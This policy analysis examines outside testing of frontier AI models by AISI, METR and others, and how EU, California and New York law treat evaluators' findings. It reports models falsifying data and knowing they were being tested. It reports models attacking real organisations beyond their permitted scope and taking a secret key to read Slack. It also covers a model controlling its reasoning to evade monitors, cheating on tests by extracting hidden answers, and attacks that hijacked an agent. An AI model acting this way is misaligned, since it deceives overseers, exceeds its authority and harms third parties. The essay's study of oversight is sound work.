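The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI reported the longest access, at five weeks, but it did not name its evaluators and released Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the testing found, or whether it was any better than the two weeks of testing at OpenAI.

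Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and only two with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In 41.1% of samples at one of its higher effort settings, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Under a rule-out standard, OpenAI would have had a reason to give Apollo more time.

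### What OpenAI knew about Astra before launch

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its most worrying findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, but OpenAI already knew about the behaviour they described.

OpenAI had also received an earlier warning about its other models. It says AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test that began on 25 July. AISI later disclosed that the agents in that incident had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

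AISI then tested Astra for similar behaviour by simulating a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the system card OpenAI published on 3 September, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI made it clearer that the internet was out of bounds, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes continued after receiving only automated replies, even when it recognised in its reasoning that they were automated.

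OpenAI included these results in the original card. The card's change log lists several revisions, the first on 9 September, and none added AISI's section. The security company Socket also described the results before that date, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

AISI's September publication gave the higher figure of 29.2%, which may reflect further runs or a different way of counting. It also compared Astra with earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed attacks far less often and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The comparison matters more than the higher figure, because OpenAI had told customers at launch that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based this on its own tests, including a simulation of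 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding sessions, in which Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol. Both results could be true, since a model might behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a difficult hacking exercise.

The system card gives no figures for earlier models in AISI's test. OpenAI has not said whether it had those figures before launch, and nothing required it to wait for them. They might have changed OpenAI's view, since a poor comparison with a predecessor counted against GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

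AISI found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which might help it evade monitoring. AISI also lacked the time to complete its tests of how this affected monitoring when Astra worked as an agent, and it said in the card that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

### Results that follow a launch

AISI's next results also came after a launch. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Both models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A mistake in setting up the network also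 gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks by then, and GPT-6 Astra for three months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI answered that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. OpenAI has a fair answer there to anyone who thinks customers can easily launch such attacks, but it doesn't dispute what the model can do once someone gets past the safeguards. The result would probably not have changed the threshold determination for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had already placed it at the Critical level.

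The finding was still useful. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised British organisations to review their risk assessments. Those organisations would have had more time to do so if they had seen the result before the launch.

A developer may have seen an evaluator's findings before a model's release even if they were published afterwards. AISI's report on GPT-5.5 appeared on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Today, about a week after the model's release, although AISI had tested the safeguards beforehand. AISI published its "pre-deployment" evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024, about two weeks after that model's release. Evaluators usually report to the developer privately first, and they have good reason to delay publication while a weakness is still open to attack. But customers, journalists and legislators cannot use an unpublished report to object to a release, so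 an evaluator that can apply pressure only by publishing loses most of that pressure if it publishes after the launch.

### How outside findings changed ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's work with two government institutes in 2025 is the best documented case of outside findings changing a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May, two months before the release of ChatGPT agent. AISI had access to prototypes of the safeguards, a version of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitored users. The two teams met about once a week. AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again.

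AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, including how it handled malicious content that could get in or out without triggering moderation. Others led it to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous requests or to improve how it enforced its rules. Towards the end, developing a successful universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI does not date the fixes, and the work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August. Because there were repeated rounds, OpenAI probably made some fixes before ChatGPT agent went on sale in July, but it is unclear how many.

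CAISI, the American institute, found its most serious problem with OpenAI's agent after the launch. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It discovered two vulnerabilities that it first believed nobody could exploit, but then found that an attacker could combine them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It let the attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

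If CAISI had stopped testing at launch, it might have recorded two harmless bugs or none. OpenAI did not have to act on either institute's findings, but most of the repairs were small enough to make without disrupting its plans. Criticism of a product's basic design is harder to address. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, but it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools. VentureBeat reports that the researchers saw this as a potential single point of failure. A company cannot redesign its safeguards in a day, so it needs this kind of finding much earlier.

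### Use inside the company

Even a thorough test in the week before release comes after the developer's own staff have started using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after broad internal deployment. If an evaluator had found on the last day of testing that the model sabotaged its users' work, many OpenAI employees would already have had access to it.

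Employees may give a model access to private code, passwords and internal systems. OpenAI simulated its staff's coding sessions using tasks from real work, and the monitor raised 34 serious flags about Astra, or about one for every 1,600 tasks. In one case the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another it changed a safeguard that allowed only the main version of a program to go live.

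The July break-in at Hugging Face also began inside OpenAI, during a cybersecurity test, so a rule about customer releases would not have prevented it. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before staff can use them as coding agents, followed by a period of restricted use. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI runs the tests itself, and its published rules for internal use do not mention any outside finding that could hold a model back.

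### What the remedies cost

A minimum test period would stop a developer from giving an evaluator only three days. The European code's 20 working days would also give evaluators time to design tests for the particular model. But a period that long could seriously delay a company that releases models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so four weeks of testing would take up more than a third of the time between them. Some of the testing could overlap with the developer's own work, but then the model may change so much that the evaluators' results no longer apply. Developers would also need staff to supervise the evaluators for longer. There are few testers, and spending four weeks on every minor update would waste their time, so it would be better to reserve the full period for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

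Testing the final version would remove doubt about whether the results apply to the product. This is feasible, since OpenAI gave GPT-5's evaluators its final candidates, and xAI says it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through its last safety tests. But if every change means testing must start again, developers have a reason not to make safety improvements in the last few weeks before release. A more practical rule would be to test a near-final version at length, then briefly retest the final one for the failures evaluators had already found. For example, Apollo could have repeated its deception tests on the final Claude Opus 4. Retesting matters less for dangerous knowledge, because late safety training may teach a model to refuse without removing the knowledge.

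Evaluators who test a model during training can report problems while the developer can still change the training. OpenAI's agreement with METR for an embedded assessment covers part of this period. But an early version may not behave like the finished one, and giving outsiders more access creates more opportunities for leaks. The tests can also cause harm. AISI's July incident happened during its own evaluation, and Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests because a third party's test environment was connected to the internet. An evaluator therefore needs strong security before it receives a dangerous model with its safeguards off, which may exclude smaller organisations.

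Staged release gives evaluators more time without keeping the model from everyone. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, and then extend them to more defenders. If a developer waited 30 days before giving a model to the general public, a report like AISI's on Astra, published on the 25th day, would arrive in time. But legitimate users outside the first group would have to wait, which would give the first group an advantage over them. The developer would also have to promise to answer any serious outside findings before beginning the next stage, or the wider release could go ahead on schedule anyway. Staged release doesn't work for a model whose weights the developer publishes.

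## Whether evaluators are independent and capable enough to hold power

An evaluator with enough time and the right version of a model may still be the wrong organisation to delay its release. Developers can object that evaluators depend on the companies they test, employ too few people, and produce measurements too uncertain to justify stopping a product. There is evidence for each objection, though some of it counts equally against the developers.

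### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Developers pick their own evaluators. Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI chose the four organisations in its November pilot. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones.

CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded assessment by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a developer they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but it could still lose other work over a harsh report.

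METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees. Foundations and individual donors provide most of its money. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. According to press reports relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an evaluator, and Goodfire declined.

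Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need repeat business from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. A developer can hardly cite this leniency as a reason to keep the decision for itself. It is a better reason to fear that evaluators would rarely use a formal power, while the public assumed that they were an effective check.

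Developers might worry more that evaluators are biased against them. METR's mission is based on the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI, and its donors presumably share that concern. But METR's record does not suggest such a bias. It accepted Anthropic's conclusions in all three of its reviews, even when it criticised the reasoning.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. According to two people familiar with the talks, they were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees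 watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Reuters also saw a contract showing that developers can already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask for such terms, but they matter more here because a company's trade secrets may also be evidence of how dangerous its model is.

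Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic thereby conceded part of the charge. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it has made major redactions, but it did not specify how much it may remove.

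Six METR employees now have the employee-level access that Amodei pledged, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, published on 15 October. Under the terms METR negotiated, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly question any redactions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic decides which evaluators get the better terms.

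The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how dependence on a developer can affect even an evaluator that controls its own conclusions. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

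The best evidence that evaluators soften their work to keep their access comes from the evaluators themselves. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, so giving evaluators formal standing could make them more independent. But if their power existed only in a voluntary contract, the pressure might get worse, because a developer that resented a delay could decline to renew the contract.

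### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any intellectual property.

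OpenAI responded that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary on the case, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the alleged violation was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

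OpenAI has published no evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts. It may have good reasons, since employers usually keep such cases private, and a company that admits evaluators needs rules about what its staff may tell them. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, though for a smaller assessment than METR had proposed. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. That would seriously weaken any system that relied on evaluators to object before a release.

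In September, evaluators had published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The dismissals suggest that protection from retaliation should also cover the developer's employees.

SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, shows the limits of setting minimum conditions for evaluations. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release but gave it four, although the standard describes 20 as often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Readers learned that the test had been rushed, but SecureBio got no more time. Evaluators can refuse work that doesn't meet the conditions, but the developer may then release the model without their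 test.

### Staff, money and security

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filing, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, so those commitments would cover more than eight years at that rate. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

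METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR lacks talent more than money. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000 when it had about 35 employees, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its new funding commitments would pay about 140 people that much for a year, but METR would have to compete for them with developers that have far more money.

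Giving embedded evaluators formal power would require many more of them. METR has six people at Anthropic. A team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people, which is most of METR's workforce, even counting the people who run its office. METR could not share a team between companies if they barred embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. Other organisations could take some of the work, but the whole field has a few dozen.

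The shortage also lowers the quality of the work. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators can publish such a report with warnings, as this team did, but a decision to stop a release would need evidence that someone had checked by hand.

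Developers can also question whether small organisations can protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, but METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. Such incidents are a reason to keep model weights and source code on the developer's own equipment, as Anthropic does by giving METR's team company hardware. They are a weaker reason to deny evaluators a say in the release, because an evaluator can object to a release without keeping the developer's confidential material on its own systems.

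### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

The strongest objection concerns reliability, and METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks, which would take a person from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

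METR (2026) published the results of all three methods. The table compares each result with a hypothetical capability threshold of 40 hours, about a working week, in a safety framework.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Compared with a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but the interval ends exactly at the threshold |
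| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but the interval begins well below the threshold |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Far above, but beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a crossing must be shown by reliable evidence, Sol would be below the threshold, because no reliable result shows that it is above. Sol would count as having crossed if a crossing must instead be ruled out, because only the usual method comes close to doing that. Even that method leaves perhaps a 2.5% chance of a horizon above 40 hours, if the interval is treated as a range of probabilities.

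As with METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, the result depends on the scoring rule. Setting the rule beforehand would stop anyone from choosing it to suit the result, but if the rule counted cheating as failure, a model that cheated more would score lower and look safer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

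METR concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warned that OpenAI could have legally blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

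METR was also reassured because OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving, which suggested that the company would notice something worse. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI disclosed that Sol was one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens the reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring, but it does not contradict METR's estimate of Sol's abilities. METR had not tested whether Sol would attack a company.

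### How much certainty a power needs

METR's three figures are a reason to limit what a single finding can trigger, whoever makes it. They don't justify leaving the decision with OpenAI, because developers' own tests have the same weaknesses and OpenAI had to interpret the same scores while it had a product to sell.

The evidence needed also depends on which power the evaluator holds. The earlier invented example counted needless safeguards on one model as a loss of one unit and a missed crossing as a loss of 50. Suppose that permanently blocking a harmless model causes a loss of 20 units. If the developer would otherwise release the model without safeguards, a block is worthwhile only when the chance of a crossing exceeds about 29%. Suppose also that a two-week delay causes a loss of 0.2 units and that retesting catches half of all crossings. The delay then prevents an average loss of 25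 units for each model that has crossed, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 0.8%. A duty to reply in writing is less of a burden than a delay.

METR's results for Sol would have been a good basis for a short delay, but not for a veto. During a delay, METR could have tried to close the loopholes in its tasks and run them again, though Sol might have found new ones. OpenAI made the model widely available 13 days after METR published. Alternatively, OpenAI could have been required to state which scoring method it accepted and why, which would have taken almost no effort.

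Capping the length and number of delays would also limit the harm a biased or mistaken evaluator could do, but it would not help if the evaluator were too timid to ask for a delay.

### What different rules on funding and selection would fix

Accreditation would let a public body check evaluators' expertise, security and conflicts of interest before they held any power. Requiring a licence, or a place on a register like the one California has created for AI auditors, would make it harder for a developer to hire a compliant but unqualified firm. But the developer could still choose the friendliest accredited firm, and strict rules against past ties to developers could exclude many of the few people who can do the work. An accredited evaluator would also have got the same three figures for Sol.

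Pooled funding would separate the evaluator's income from the company it assesses. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term. Pooling would remove the direct payment to Accenture but change little for METR, which already takes no money from developers and still needs their models, computing power and goodwill. If the developers funded the pool, they might also control it together. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

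If a third party assigned evaluators to developers, an evaluator could publish an adverse finding without losing its next assignment. Developers would no longer choose their evaluators, which neither accreditation nor pooled funding prevents, and "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the most agreeable assessor, would be much harder. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which public bodies broker relationships between evaluators and companies. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that the assigning body would need protection from political pressure. Assignment would also achieve little if developers could refuse to admit the evaluator or decide what it saw.

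None of these rules would make the tests more accurate. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test cannot show whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour better, because checking that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. No rule about who appoints evaluators can make their findings reliable unless the evaluators have this access and enough trained people to use it.

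## What weight the law gives to external findings

Evaluators get most of their rights from contracts, which a developer can let lapse. Several governments have now put some of these matters into law. These laws can be compared by whether a developer must seek, publish or answer an outside finding, and whether the finding can delay or block a release. The European Commission has the strongest power, because it can order a model off the market. American states have mostly required developers to publish and follow their own safety rules, and they leave it to an attorney general to prove any violation in court.

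### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones, whose harms could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model on its own initiative. The Commission therefore has the final say over the developer on whether these duties apply, while the developer still decides whether a model crosses the thresholds in its own framework.

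Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing as an option where appropriate, but the Act itself does not require it, so a developer could do all its testing in-house and still comply.

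The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code.

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine.

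An evaluator's best way to get these powers used is through a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. Companies that build products on a model have a right to complain that its developer has broken the rules. The Act gives no such right to an evaluator that tested the model, though the evaluator can still write to the panel or the AI Office.

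In the example of the model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems, the evaluator could take its result to the panel. If the panel agreed and issued an alert, the AI Office could ask the developer for its search of the training data, appoint biologists to write new problems, and test the model again. The release would still go ahead on 1 March, because the Act does not make a developer wait for approval. If the new problems confirmed the result, the Commission could require stronger safeguards or a withdrawal, and the developer's belief that the model was below its own threshold would not be a defence.

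### How the Code of Practice decides whether a risk is acceptable

The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not must convince the Commission another way. Meta declined to sign that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

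Under that chapter, the developer decides whether the risks from its model are acceptable. It must write down its criteria beforehand, generally as tiers of risk defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for instance, the tier for hacking begins when a model can solve, half the time, attack exercises that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that developers are free to choose others, so two signatories could set different thresholds.

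The developer must add a safety margin that reflects how uncertain its evidence is, including the chance that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. This moves the Code towards the rule-out standard, since weak tests should make a developer more cautious. But the Code doesn't fix the size of the margin. The developer in the laboratory example would have to explain why its margin still covered the possibility that the fourteen correct answers showed real ability. Citing its suspicion about published exercises would not be enough.

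Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, holding the model back, or withdrawing one already on sale, and then assess the risks again. METR's example framework gives evaluators a modest part in this process, saying that independent external assessment "may inform decisions". A signatory can therefore be bound to act on an adverse finding if it agrees with the finding, but can continue with the model if it disagrees.

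The developer makes the first determination, and only the Commission can overturn it, whereas under the voluntary frameworks nobody outside the company can. But the Commission will usually consider the question late. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it puts the model on the market, or it may send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. There is no waiting period for the office to read the report before customers get the model.

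### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

The Code goes further than the Act in requiring outside tests. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant field and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

External evaluators must also get adequate access, but the Code is vague about how much that is. Charnock and colleagues' study of evaluators' access points out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and matches these to three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers, with little information about how the developer built it. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues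 think the highest level may suit cases in which a deployment decision depends on the evaluators' results. A developer that offers only the lowest level could still argue that it has followed best practice, and the Code gives evaluators no way to insist on more.

A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared or has been through the Code's full assessment. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. It must not introduce materially different ways of causing harm, and the developer must know of no other difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. This seems sensible for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model. A new flagship should rarely qualify, because developers normally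 release one when it scores better than the last. But the developer picks the benchmarks and makes the comparison. If it had left out the twenty laboratory problems, it might never have commissioned the test that raised the concern.

The other exemption applies when a signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people do this work, so developers may need the exemption fairly often, especially for biology tests that require specialist laboratories. The exemption also gives developers little reason to search hard. The duty to allow for uncertainty is meant to correct for this, but it will work only if the developer or the AI Office takes it seriously.

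The signatory must give the AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain which exemption applied. It must also justify its decision to proceed and say whether outside evaluators' input informed that decision. This comes close to a duty to respond to the evaluator's findings, but the response goes to the AI Office rather than the evaluator. A developer that overruled its evaluator would have to give its reasons to a body that could reopen the decision. The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

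Outside evaluators gain somewhat more access and protection once the model is on the market. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions. In METR's example framework, this includes access to the model's reasoning and to versions with minimal safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy, which may not normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. Anthropic's contract with METR in early 2026 gave the company a general veto over publication, so an evaluator relying on the Code's rules would be in a better position than METR was, though only after the model's release.

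### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess dangerous abilities and how the results affect their decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

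SB 53 also requires the developer to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not set a minimum number of outside tests or specify who should conduct them or how much time the testers should have. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how extensively third-party evaluators were involved.

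That duty covers the evaluators' involvement but not their conclusions. In the laboratory example, the developer could report that an independent organisation had tested the model's biological abilities without publishing the evaluator's opinion that the model had probably crossed the threshold. It would also not have to respond to the evaluator or delay the release.

SB 53 gives the finding some indirect force through its ban on misleading statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published "our testing found no significant biological risk" while holding the evaluator's contrary memo would struggle to use that exemption.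 If it published the evaluator's finding along with its reasons for doubting it, it would probably be safe. The law therefore gives a developer a reason to disclose an adverse finding, although it doesn't plainly require disclosure.

Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a failure to follow the framework. For companies of this size, the embarrassment matters more than the money. The developer can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. As the Midas Project complained, this may let a developer drop a promise it cannot meet.

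The duty to report incidents did not help much with the break-in at Hugging Face. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to that category, and only when a test is designed to bring out such behaviour. It is debatable whether a hacking test meets that condition, but a company could easily argue that it didn't have to report.

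SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required an annual third-party audit. Under that prohibition, an evaluator's warning could have been the main evidence that a release was unlawful. SB 53 allows a developer to release a dangerous model if the developer has followed its own framework and been honest about the risk.

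### Verifiers and auditors

California added two laws on outside assessors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register for AI auditors. Registration can make it easier to identify an auditor with a poor record, but it does not change what a developer has to do with an auditor's findings.

The other law, SB 813, began in 2025 as a proposal by state senator Jerry McNerney to have private organisations certify AI models. Under the original proposal, a developer could use a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries the model had caused. This would give developers a reason to seek verification without requiring it. A developer that received an adverse finding would lose the certificate, and with it the defence, but could still release the model.

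Whether such a benefit improves safety depends heavily on how demanding the certificate is. If verifiers were strict, developers would have to make improvements to get legal protection. If they were lenient, injured people would lose a claim and gain little in return, and developers would have reason to seek out the lenient ones. A larger problem is that protection from lawsuits is worth most for ordinary injuries and less for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway.

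Illinois's SB 315 instead requires an independent audit every year. A developer under such a law cannot avoid outside scrutiny by deciding that a model is below a threshold, as Anthropic can under its own policy.

Annual audits are still infrequent compared with releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and a company at that pace could release four or five flagship models between audits. In the laboratory example, an auditor who arrived in September would be reviewing a six-month-old decision. An auditor checking whether the company followed its own framework could establish whether staff sent the evaluator's memo to the right executives, but could conclude that the executives were wrong only if the audit also covered whether the safeguards were adequate. Even then, the audit would mainly influence the next release. For the current model, an adverse opinion would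 be most useful as evidence for a regulator or a court.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a rule barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended text dropped that rule and closely follows California's SB 53.

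The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
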